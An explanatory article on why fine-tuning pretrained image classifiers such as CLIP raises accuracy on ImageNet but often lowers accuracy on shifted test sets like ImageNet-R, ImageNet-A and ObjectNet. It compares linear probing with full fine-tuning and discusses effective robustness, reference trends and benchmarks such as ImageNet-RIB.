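# Why fine-tuning can make pretrained models more accurate on the target task and less robust to distribution shift

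## Pretrained classifiers, fine-tuning and shifted test sets

Fine-tuning adapts a neural network to a particular task. Developers first train the network on a large, general dataset (pretraining) and then continue training it on a smaller dataset for the task. In image classification, fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on new images from the same source as the task's dataset. But it can lower accuracy on images of the same objects from a different source, such as sketches when the dataset held photographs. Researchers call this change of source a distribution shift, and call a classifier robust when its accuracy holds up under the shift.

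Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a dataset with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes and a separate test set from the same source. A classifier's in-distribution accuracy is its accuracy on that test set, and its shifted accuracy is its accuracy on a test set for the same task with images from a different source. The term "in-distribution" fits only loosely when a model never trained on ImageNet, so *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) avoids it, but the measurement is the same.

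### How CLIP classifies without task training

Most of these experiments use CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. The text is whatever accompanied the image, so nobody had to sort the images into classes. They trained two networks together from scratch on these pairs. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length.

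Training goes through the pairs in batches of 32,768. For each batch the computer takes the cosine similarity of every image vector with every text vector, which makes just over a billion similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to real pairs. Write s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and text j. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ],

where τ, the temperature, is a scaling number that training adjusts along with the weights. The loss is small when the image's own text scores far above all the others in the batch. Each text has the same kind of loss, computed over all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. Matching images and texts end up with similar vectors and mismatched ones with dissimilar vectors.

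Classification reuses this ability. To sort images into lemons, bananas and so on, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and runs the sentences through the text encoder. CLIP then assigns each image to the class whose sentence vector is closest to the image's vector. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on the dataset it is classifying. Their use of the term is broader than the earlier one in computer vision, which usually meant recognising categories absent from training. CLIP's 400 million training pairs almost certainly include lemons, but CLIP was never trained on ImageNet's lemon images with ImageNet's labels.

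The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine), and captions on the web are rarely single words. Putting the name into "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the name alone, and averaging the vectors of 80 sentence templates added another 3.5 points.

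It is easy to miss that the sentence vectors amount to a linear classifier. Let g(x) be the vector of image x, with d entries, and let h(s₁), …, h(sₖ) be the vectors of the k class sentences, all of them scaled to length one so that cosine similarity is a plain dot product. Put the sentence vectors side by side as the columns of a d × k matrix W. The class scores are then

f(x) = g(x)ᵀW,

which, apart from the scaling, is what the last layer of an ordinary image classifier computes. For the best CLIP model of 2021, d is 768, so its ImageNet classifier is a matrix of 768,000 numbers that came from text instead of from labelled images. Once the matrix exists, the text encoder has no further part in classifying. With it CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as the original ResNet-50, a widely used network that had trained on all 1.28 million labelled examples.

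### Linear probe and full fine-tuning

A classifier of this form has two parts. The layers of the feature extractor turn an input into a vector of features, and the head, the final linear layer, turns those features into class scores. In CLIP, the image encoder is the feature extractor and the matrix W is the head.

Someone with labelled data for a task can adapt either the head alone or the whole model. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum, over the labelled images, of −log of the probability the model assigns to the correct class, usually with an added penalty on large weights. A linear probe fits only the head's weights, W, and keeps the feature extractor's weights, V, frozen at their pretrained values. Full fine-tuning trains V and W together, and its head can start from random numbers or, with CLIP, from the sentence vectors.

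Linear probing trains only a new classifier on top of the pretrained features, so a sketch of a lemon keeps its original features. Full fine-tuning can change the features of every image, including kinds of image that aren't in the task's dataset.

Earlier studies had found that full fine-tuning beats a linear probe on most image datasets. Radford and colleagues still used linear probes for their main comparisons because they wanted to judge the features that pretraining had produced, and fine-tuning can repair poor features and so hide flaws in the pretraining. Linear probes also took less work. Testing 66 models on 27 datasets already meant 1,782 separate tuning jobs, and full fine-tuning has many more settings to tune.

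### Five shifted versions of ImageNet

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate synthetic shifts, in which someone alters existing images by adding noise, blur or adversarial perturbations, from natural shifts, in which the images are unmodified but come from a different source. The research on fine-tuning CLIP relies mainly on five natural shifts:

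- ImageNetV2 is a fresh test set whose makers followed the original collection process closely, as they explain in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).
- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), holds 30,000 renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, consists of sketch-like images and matches ImageNet's validation set in categories and scale.
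- ObjectNet, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, shows objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, holds 7,500 natural images from 200 classes, all of which ResNet-50 models misclassified.

Results on ImageNet-A need careful interpretation because Hendrycks and colleagues chose its images using the errors of one type of model. They downloaded images from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and discarded an image if their two ResNet-50s classified any of ten crops of it correctly or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Graduate students then selected clear, unambiguous images from the remainder. For dragonflies, the ResNet-50 filter reduced 81,413 downloaded images to 8,925, and the later steps reduced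 these to 80. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people still classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. A ResNet-50 scores close to zero because of the filtering, and similar networks also do badly. A DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, reached about 2%.

ImageNetV2 is at the other extreme, because its makers matched ImageNet as closely as they could. An average over the five sets therefore combines very different shifts from the training data. The sets remain in standard use, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses four of them.

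### The reference trend

Before CLIP, a model's accuracy on shifted test sets looked predictable from its ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including 78 standard models trained only on ImageNet with no special measures for robustness. These ranged from AlexNet, an early deep network, to the much more accurate EfficientNet family. When shifted accuracy is plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the 78 standard models fall close to one curve. On logit axes, which replace an accuracy p with log(p/(1 − p)), the curve becomes a straight line. The line's r², the share of variation it accounts for, rounds to 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and is 0.95 on ObjectNet.

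This curve is the reference trend. An ordinary model's accuracy on ImageNet predicts its accuracy on the shifted set within narrow limits, whatever its architecture. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reported that models rank almost exactly the same on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, and that each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brings more than one extra point on ImageNetV2. ImageNet-A is an exception because its trend bends sharply at the accuracy of a ResNet-50. Weaker models score near chance and stronger ones improve steeply, as one would expect from the way its makers selected the images.

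All the standard models do worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although people find the two about equally hard. Most models of the time that used special data augmentation or adversarial training were still on or near the curve relating accuracy on the two test sets. The main exceptions were trained on far larger and more varied datasets, and the best of the highly accurate ones was only one to two percentage points above the curve. Dataset size alone was not enough, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images was slightly below the curve. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) later found that adding training data from the same distribution moves a model along the curve but does not move it off the curve.

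### CLIP above the curve, and the first report of a loss

Zero-shot CLIP sat well above the curve. Radford and colleagues compared their best model with a ResNet-101 of the same ImageNet accuracy, and Schmidt's slides in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models* give CLIP's gains on shifted data as 6, 51, 40, 35 and 74 percentage points. Part of this advantage is an artefact, because ImageNet-A consists of images that a close relative of the ResNet-101 had failed on. That objection doesn't apply to ImageNet-R, where CLIP scored 88.9%, or to ObjectNet. The advantage seems specific to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than the corresponding standard models on other kinds of shift, so "robust" here doesn't imply protection against an adversary.

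One possible explanation for ordinary models' poor accuracy on shifted test sets was that they had been trained on the benchmark itself. OpenAI's announcement of CLIP compares them to a student who has studied only the questions from past exams. To test this explanation, CLIP's developers fitted a linear probe to its features on the ImageNet training set and measured its accuracy on other test sets. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for the best CLIP model of 2021.

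| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | −4.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 66.2 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | −1.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.3 | 71.8 | −1.5 |

The zero-shot figure for ObjectNet, 70.0%, comes from Wortsman and colleagues, who report it for sentences containing ImageNet's class names. Radford and colleagues also report 72.3%, which zero-shot CLIP reached with ObjectNet's own class names. The 70.0% figure is the fairer starting point because a probe fitted to ImageNet's classes cannot switch to ObjectNet's names.

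The 9.2-point gain on ImageNet equaled about three years of progress in the field at the time. Among ordinary models, a gain of that size comes with clear gains on the shifted sets too. Here, accuracy improved only on ImageNetV2, the set that most resembles ImageNet, and average accuracy on the other four fell by 3.3 points. Radford and colleagues also tested two sets of video frames and found no significant change. Average accuracy over all seven sets fell slightly.

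The same team fitted heads to 1, 2, 4 and up to 128 labelled images per class, and CLIP's lead over the reference trend gradually shrank as the number grew. With the full training set, most of the lead had gone. At the same ImageNet accuracy, zero-shot CLIP was notably more robust than a head fitted to a few labelled images, so the lead didn't shrink simply because higher accuracy left less room for it.

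Radford and colleagues wrote that they had no confident answer as to why this happened, or whether it would happen under full fine-tuning, since their probe had left the feature extractor unchanged. Wortsman and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same CLIP model. Its accuracy reached 86.2% on ImageNet, a little above the linear probe's, but averaged 68.6% on the five shifted sets, against 73.4% in their own zero-shot run. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a smaller CLIP model. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 68.4% to 81.3% on ImageNet and from 61.9% to 70.6% on ImageNetV2, but lowered it from 77.6% to 65.6% on ImageNet-R. Fine-tuned CLIP models still generally remain more robust than ordinary ones. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared models with several kinds of feature extractor and found that their robustness dropped after fine-tuning on ImageNet but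 stayed significant for almost all pretraining datasets.

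## Two meanings of losing robustness

Saying that fine-tuning made CLIP less robust can mean two things. The fine-tuned model may classify fewer shifted images correctly than the pretrained model did. It may also lose its lead over ordinary models, so that it classifies no more shifted images correctly than an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy. This second loss can occur even when fine-tuning raises accuracy on the shifted images. Fully fine-tuned CLIP shows both losses on ImageNet-A but only the second on ImageNetV2.

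Taori and colleagues have a formula for each. Relative robustness is the difference that a training method makes to shifted accuracy:

τ = shifted accuracy with the method − shifted accuracy without it.

If the method is fine-tuning, τ is the fine-tuned model's shifted accuracy minus the pretrained model's. Effective robustness compares a single model f with the reference trend:

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f).

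Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the reference trend gives for an in-distribution accuracy of x. An ordinary model has ρ close to zero, and a model above the trend has positive ρ.

Papers use "robustness" for different quantities. Wortsman and colleagues call a model robust if its ρ is positive. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), which tests a complexity penalty while fine-tuning two CLIP models, bases its case for better robustness on the in-distribution and shifted accuracies themselves.

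Taori and colleagues explain the need for effective robustness (ρ) with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, a loss of 5 points. Model B scores 90% and 76%, a loss of 14 points. If the shifted set were ImageNetV2, the trend would predict a shifted accuracy of about 68.8% for A and 82.3% for B, so A's effective robustness would be +6.2 points and B's −6.3. B would still be the better choice for classifying the shifted images, because its accuracy on them is higher.

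### Fitting the reference trend

β comes from a regression on ordinary models. The simplest version is a straight line through the raw accuracies, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* gives one for ImageNetV2: 1.11 times the ImageNet accuracy, minus 20.2 points. It describes the tested models well, but for a model with 15% on ImageNet it gives a negative accuracy.

The logit scale avoids this because a logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, has no upper or lower limit. A line fitted on this scale always converts back to an accuracy between 0 and 100%. The scale also accounts for percentage points being harder to gain near the top. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does going from 90% to 93.1%.

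Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, compared the scales on the published ImageNetV2 results. The line accounted for 98.4% of the variation on raw accuracies and 99.6% on the logit scale. The probit scale, which uses the normal distribution in place of the logit formula, reached 99.5%, so there is little to choose between those two. Their logit fit is

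β(x) = logit⁻¹[0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896],

where logit⁻¹ turns a logit back into an accuracy. In terms of odds, one raises the model's ImageNet odds to the power 0.9225 and multiplies by 0.613 to get its expected odds on ImageNetV2.

### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman and colleagues measured the accuracy of the best CLIP model of 2021 zero-shot, with a linear probe fitted to ImageNet, and after full fine-tuning on ImageNet. The accuracies below are percentages from their own runs, so they differ slightly from OpenAI's.

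| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Change under full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | +9.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | −12.3 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | −4.8 |

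On ImageNetV2, fine-tuning looks like a success until one works out the expected accuracy. The zero-shot model gets 76.6% of ImageNet right and 23.4% wrong, which is odds of 3.27. Raised to the power 0.9225, that is 2.99, and multiplying by 0.613 gives 1.83. Odds of 1.83 correspond to an accuracy of 64.7%. The model actually scores 70.5%, so its effective robustness is +5.8 points. The same steps for all three models give:

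| Model | Expected on ImageNetV2 | Actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 64.7 | 70.5 | +5.8 |
| Linear probe | 75.5 | 75.8 | +0.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.9 | 76.8 | −0.1 |

An ordinary model that improved from 76.6% to 86.2% on ImageNet would gain about 12 points on ImageNetV2. CLIP started above the trend and gained only 6.3 points, which put it on the trend. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so each accuracy has a margin of error of up to about one point. Within that margin, the two adapted models are indistinguishable from ordinary ones, while the zero-shot model is clearly different. The result depends slightly on the choice of scale. With a straight line fitted to raw accuracies, effective robustness would fall from +5.7 to +1.3, leaving a small part of CLIP's lead over ordinary models.

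This calculation is valid only if the fit and the CLIP results use the same version of ImageNetV2. Accuracies on a version containing only the easiest candidate images almost exactly match those on the original ImageNet, so a fit for one selection of images fails on another. The fit is for the main version, MatchedFrequency. For networks with 82.9%, 78.3% and 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet, it gives 72.4%, 66.7% and 43.8%, close to the published accuracies of 72.2%, 67.0% and 44.0%. The CLIP results appear to use the same version. Andreassen and colleagues found no effective robustness in OpenAI's linear probe, and the formula gives 75.8% for that probe, close to the 75.9% that OpenAI reported. Wortsman and colleagues' own probe scores almost the same, whereas on the easiest images it should have scored close to its 85% on ImageNet.

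On ImageNet-A, fine-tuned CLIP does worse in both senses. Accuracy falls from 77.7% to 65.4%, and effective robustness must fall by more, because β rises with ImageNet accuracy. The table doesn't give enough information to calculate how much more, because Taori and colleagues plot ImageNet-A against accuracy on the same 200 ImageNet classes, not all 1,000. The trend bends, so they fit it in two pieces. Above the bend, each extra percentage point on ImageNet corresponds to at least eight on ImageNet-A.

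Accuracy also falls outright on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. ImageNet-A accounts for about half of the fall in the five-set average, which calls for caution because of how Hendrycks and colleagues selected its images. But the average of the other four sets still falls by 2.9 points.

### Hard cases for the definition

When in-distribution accuracy rises and shifted accuracy falls, effective robustness always falls. But effective robustness can also fall when both accuracies rise, as it did for CLIP on ImageNetV2. Andreassen and colleagues saw the same thing in other pretrained models during fine-tuning. Such a model is still more accurate on the shifted test set than it was before fine-tuning, but its lead over ordinary models with the same in-distribution accuracy has shrunk.

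That hope was arithmetically possible. A model with 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet could have an effective robustness of up to 23 points, which would put it at 100% on ImageNetV2. If it were as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, as people roughly are, its effective robustness would be 9.3 points, more than that of zero-shot CLIP.

A weak model can have high effective robustness. A classifier that scored 30% on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 would be 8.1 points above the trend but wrong most of the time. Andreassen and colleagues found a real but less extreme case in Big Transfer (BiT), a family of image classifiers from Google. They took a BiT model trained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million labelled images, and matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's so that the model could classify ImageNet images without further training. It scored about five points below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but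 had the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Taori and colleagues found that the two measures can disagree for adversarially trained models, which learn from images altered to cause mistakes. One test set, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, contains short runs of nearly identical video frames and scores a model on its worst frame in each run. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on this set. But the ResNet-50s among them had a relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning that ordinary training would have given higher accuracy on the shifted frames. The models were above the trend because adversarial training had greatly lowered their accuracy on the standard frames, which in turn lowered the accuracy the trend predicted on the shifted frames. This is why Taori and colleagues say a useful method should raise both effective and relative robustness.

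Effective robustness can also change while the weights stay the same. One test set of YouTube clips includes the class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet classifier can only use its nearest classes, which are baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. With CLIP, one can write a sentence about a person instead. Radford and colleagues wrote new class sentences for each test set and raised zero-shot CLIP's average effective robustness by five points, mostly through large gains on a few sets.

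### Whether ImageNet is the right yardstick

The reference trend describes models trained on ImageNet, but zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that this makes the comparison unfair to the ImageNet models. A model trained on other images does worse on ImageNet's test set than a comparable ImageNet model. Because its in-distribution accuracy is low, β gives a low expected accuracy under shift, which the model can easily exceed.

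The test used 36 ImageNet models and 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million image-text pairs. On a plot of ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models and so looked more robust. On a plot of the same ImageNetV2 accuracies against accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models, so which group looked more robust depended on which training set the in-distribution test matched.

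YFCC images have no class labels, so Shi and colleagues created some automatically. They matched each image's tags with ImageNet's class names, kept images that matched exactly one class, and held out 50 images for each class with at least 100. This gave 22,550 test images in 451 classes. They did the same with the captions in a 15-million-pair sample of LAION, another collection from the web. Their version of effective robustness uses both in-distribution accuracies, x on ImageNet and y on the web test set:

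β(x, y) = logit⁻¹[a · logit(x) + b · logit(y) + c],

with a, b and c fitted by least squares. The trend becomes a plane instead of a line. To give the regression a good spread of models, they also trained on subsets of each dataset and on mixtures of the two.

The plane fits much better where web-trained CLIP had looked most exceptional. For the ImageNet and LAION models on ImageNet-R, r² rises from 0.216 with ImageNet accuracy alone to 0.982 with both accuracies. The next table shows average effective robustness, in percentage points, over four shifted sets for CLIP models before and after full fine-tuning on ImageNet. It omits ImageNet-A, which Shi and colleagues excluded because of its filtering.

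| CLIP models | Using ImageNet accuracy only | Using both accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC, zero-shot | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| Trained on YFCC, fine-tuned | −0.99 | −0.25 |
| Trained on LAION, zero-shot | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| Trained on LAION, fine-tuned | −1.29 | +2.01 |

When the formula includes both accuracies, zero-shot CLIP has almost no advantage for fine-tuning to remove. After fine-tuning, the YFCC models lose about one point on average and the LAION models gain two. However, the groups being compared don't match model for model, and the LAION gain is uneven, with +7.5 on ImageNet-Sketch and −2.3 on ObjectNet after fine-tuning.

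The zero-shot rows deserve less weight because Shi and colleagues included the web-trained models in the regression, and least squares tends to leave small average errors for the models it is fitted to. Their better evidence comes from models they kept out of the fit, which were LAION-trained CLIP models from the open-source project OpenCLIP. Average effective robustness for these models fell from 22.6 points using ImageNet accuracy alone to 1.3 using both, though it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

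*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* supports the view that the advantage comes from the training images. CLIP models trained on ImageNet images with captions roughly followed the same trend as classifiers trained on those images without captions, and none came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models. Learning from text was not enough to make a model more robust than the trend predicts. Whether the benefit of broader data counts as "robustness" depends partly on one's purpose. A developer who needs to classify sketches gains from a model that has seen sketches on the web, however it scores on a fairer comparison. Shi and colleagues note that the shifted sets may be less unusual for web-trained models than for ImageNet ones.

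Their measure can't be computed for the CLIP model in the worked example because it requires a test set drawn from the training data, and OpenAI's training data is private. The measure can also miss losses caused by fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning on ImageNet makes a model worse at classifying both web images and sketches. The lower accuracy on the web test set then lowers the expected accuracy on sketches, so effective robustness can stay near zero even though the model has become worse at both.

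The objection weakens the case for damage most on ImageNetV2, where the fine-tuned model is more accurate than the zero-shot one and the lead it lost may have been partly an artifact of how the lead was measured. The linear probe loses nearly all of the lead on ImageNetV2 with its feature extractor frozen, so damaged features can't be the reason for that loss. Radford and colleagues took the gain on ImageNetV2 alone as a sign that what CLIP learns from ImageNet's labels applies mainly to images very similar to ImageNet's.

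Outright drops in accuracy under distribution shift can be measured without a reference trend, so the objection doesn't apply to them. Full fine-tuning and the linear probe differ by only one point on ImageNet, but full fine-tuning is 5.5 points worse on ImageNet-R, 3.9 on ObjectNet and 10.7 on ImageNet-A. Because the linear probe kept CLIP's original features and full fine-tuning changed them, these differences are better evidence than trend-based measures that changing the features reduced accuracy under shift.

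## When full fine-tuning lowers shifted accuracy and when it raises it

The evidence so far comes mostly from CLIP and ImageNet. Results on full fine-tuning conflict for other models and datasets, partly because studies use different baselines. Some studies compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, while others compare it with a linear probe fitted to the same data. Pretrained models without a text encoder can only be compared with a probe, because they need a trained head to classify anything.

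### Full fine-tuning against linear probing on ten shifts

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) used both methods to train models on six datasets and tested them on ten shifted sets. For ImageNet, they started from a CLIP vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) that was smaller than the CLIP model in the tables above. For the other five datasets, they used ResNet-50s pretrained in several ways, including CLIP and MoCo-v2, a method that learns from unlabelled images.

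The shifts vary widely. In DomainNet, the training images are sketches and the shifted images are photographs, clip art and paintings. Living-17 and Entity-30 keep the same classes but change the subtypes. For example, the training images of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the shifted images show brown bears and polar bears. FMoW contains satellite images, with North America used for training and Africa and Europe for the shifted test. CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes. Its shifted counterparts are STL, a separate collection, and CIFAR-10.1, which was collected by a process that closely followed the original.

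Kumar and colleagues chose all settings on in-distribution validation data, as a developer with no labelled examples of the coming shift would have to. They used the shifted images only for the final test. They tried six learning rates (the size of each step in training) for full fine-tuning and a range of penalties on large weights for the linear probe, and averaged three runs. For ImageNet, where training takes more compute, they tried three learning rates and ran each once. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with FT for full fine-tuning and LP for the linear probe.

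| Training data and shifted set | In-distribution, FT | In-distribution, LP | Shifted, FT | Shifted, LP | Shifted, FT minus LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 84.5 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 79.7 | −24.2 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-R | 81.7 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 70.6 | −18.2 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 79.7 | 27.8 | 45.7 | −17.9 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch | 81.7 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 46.4 | −5.9 |
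| FMoW, North America to Africa and Europe | 56.5 | 49.1 | 32.0 | 36.6 | −4.6 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 97.1 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 82.2 | −4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 97.3 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 85.1 | −2.7 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | 93.6 | 90.6 | 60.7 | 63.2 | −2.5 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 69.7 | +1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 | +9.6 |
| Average (six datasets, ten shifts) | 85.1 | 82.9 | 59.3 | 66.2 | −6.9 |

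Full fine-tuning is 2.2 points more accurate in-distribution and 6.9 points less accurate under shift. DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for most of the gap under shift. Without them, full fine-tuning is only 1.2 points less accurate on average, although it is still worse on five of the seven remaining test sets.

DomainNet has the widest gap, but full fine-tuning is also 4.9 points worse there on held-out sketches, so DomainNet doesn't show a tradeoff between the two kinds of accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, at about 20,000 images, may have been too small. A shortage of data can't fully explain the losses, though, because ImageNet has over a million training images and its gaps on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are nearly as wide.

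Those two gaps are also wider than the 5.5 and 10.7 points that Wortsman and colleagues measured. Their CLIP model was larger, and they started the head from CLIP's sentence vectors, whereas Kumar and colleagues started it from random numbers. The starting head is central to Kumar and colleagues' theory of why shifted accuracy falls.

Full fine-tuning is more accurate than linear probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two sets closest to the original data. The CIFAR-10 results are the most informative because they compare the same two models throughout. The fine-tuned model beats the linear probe by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10's own test images and by 9.6 on CIFAR-10.1, but is 2.7 points less accurate on STL. Whether a fine-tuned model is more robust than a linear probe therefore depends on the shift.

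### ImageNet-RIB and the size of the pretraining data

A linear probe is itself an adapted model, so these results don't show whether full fine-tuning made a model worse than it had been. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024, since revised) measure that change directly in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, using a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark). They fine-tune a model on one of eight datasets related to ImageNet, rather than on ImageNet itself, the usual training set, and test it on the other seven. They repeat this for each of the eight datasets.

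Five of the eight shifted sets are the familiar ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The other three are altered copies of ImageNet's validation photographs. Software turns the photographs into cartoons for ImageNet-Cartoon and drawings for ImageNet-Drawing, while ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions.

For fine-tuning on set i, the robustness improvement is

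RIᵢ = (1/7) Σⱼ [A(i, j) − A₀(j)],

where the sum runs over the seven other sets j, A(i, j) is the accuracy on set j after fine-tuning on set i, and A₀(j) is the accuracy on set j before. Each term is the relative robustness of Taori and colleagues. The mean of RIᵢ over all eight choices of i is the model's overall score. A score of −10 means that fine-tuning on one set cost an average of ten percentage points on the others.

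In the main experiments, every model had already trained on ImageNet after its first pretraining, so all began with a head for the same 1,000 classes. The next table covers vision transformers of one size. The "before" column gives each model's average accuracy on the eight sets, and the "after" column adds the change Hwang and colleagues report. AugReg is a training recipe with heavier image augmentation and regularisation.

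| First pretraining data | Before | After full fine-tuning | Change | Change with a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.28 million images, AugReg | 42.7 | 44.0 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million images | 50.1 | 50.0 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-21K, AugReg | 57.8 | 52.3 | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data, 400 million images | 60.6 | 22.6 | −38.0 | −2.0 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion images | 61.5 | 23.4 | −38.1 | −2.0 |

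The two models with web-scale pretraining started as the most accurate and finished far below the model trained only on ImageNet. Their higher starting accuracy gave them more room to fall but explains little of the drop, since the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg started less than four points below the LAION-2B model and lost 5.5 points, compared with 38 for the LAION-2B model.

The web-trained models in this table are CLIP models and the others aren't, so CLIP's training method could be the cause. To check, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models directly from their zero-shot classifiers, without the intermediate ImageNet training. Among models with the same architecture, the one pretrained on 100 million LAION images lost 7.3 points, the one pretrained on 400 million lost 23.8, and the one pretrained on 2 billion lost 33.0. These losses reversed the models' ranking. The 100-million model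 went from the lowest of the three, at 38.6%, to the highest, at about 31%, while the 2-billion model fell from 48.7% to about 16%. Architecture also matters. Of two models pretrained on LAION-2B, a convolutional network lost 16.9 points and a vision transformer lost 37.4.

Newer encoders also lost a lot of accuracy on the other seven sets. SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's loss with one that scores each image-text pair separately, fell by 21.3 points from an average of 60.6%. Its 2025 successor, SigLIP 2, fell by 25.7 points from 59.3%. OpenAI's CLIP transformer with the same patch size fell further, by 31.2 points, but either SigLIP encoder would still have been much more accurate on those seven sets if left frozen.

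The size of these drops depends on the training recipe, so they are a poor guide to the drops other projects will see. Hwang and colleagues trained every model for ten epochs at one learning rate, whereas Kumar and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each dataset. When Hwang and colleagues lowered the rate for the LAION-2B model, its drop shrank but stayed well above the 5.5-point drop of the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg. The ranking of the models therefore looks more reliable than the 38-point figure.

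### Cases in which full fine-tuning helps

Fine-tuning can't lower a model's shifted accuracy by much if that accuracy is already low. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, pretrained on the 15 million pairs of YFCC, averaged 15.3% on the eight ImageNet-RIB sets, and full fine-tuning lowered that average by 2.6 points. The same is true on WILDS, a benchmark of shifts from practical applications that includes satellite images and wildlife photographs. If a zero-shot model classifies fewer than 30% of such images correctly, its accuracy can fall by less than 30 points but rise by more than 70.

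However, full fine-tuning can improve on a poor zero-shot model without being the best way to adapt it. On FMoW, the WILDS satellite dataset in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, full fine-tuning was 7.4 points more accurate than the linear probe on North America but 4.6 points less accurate on Africa and Europe.

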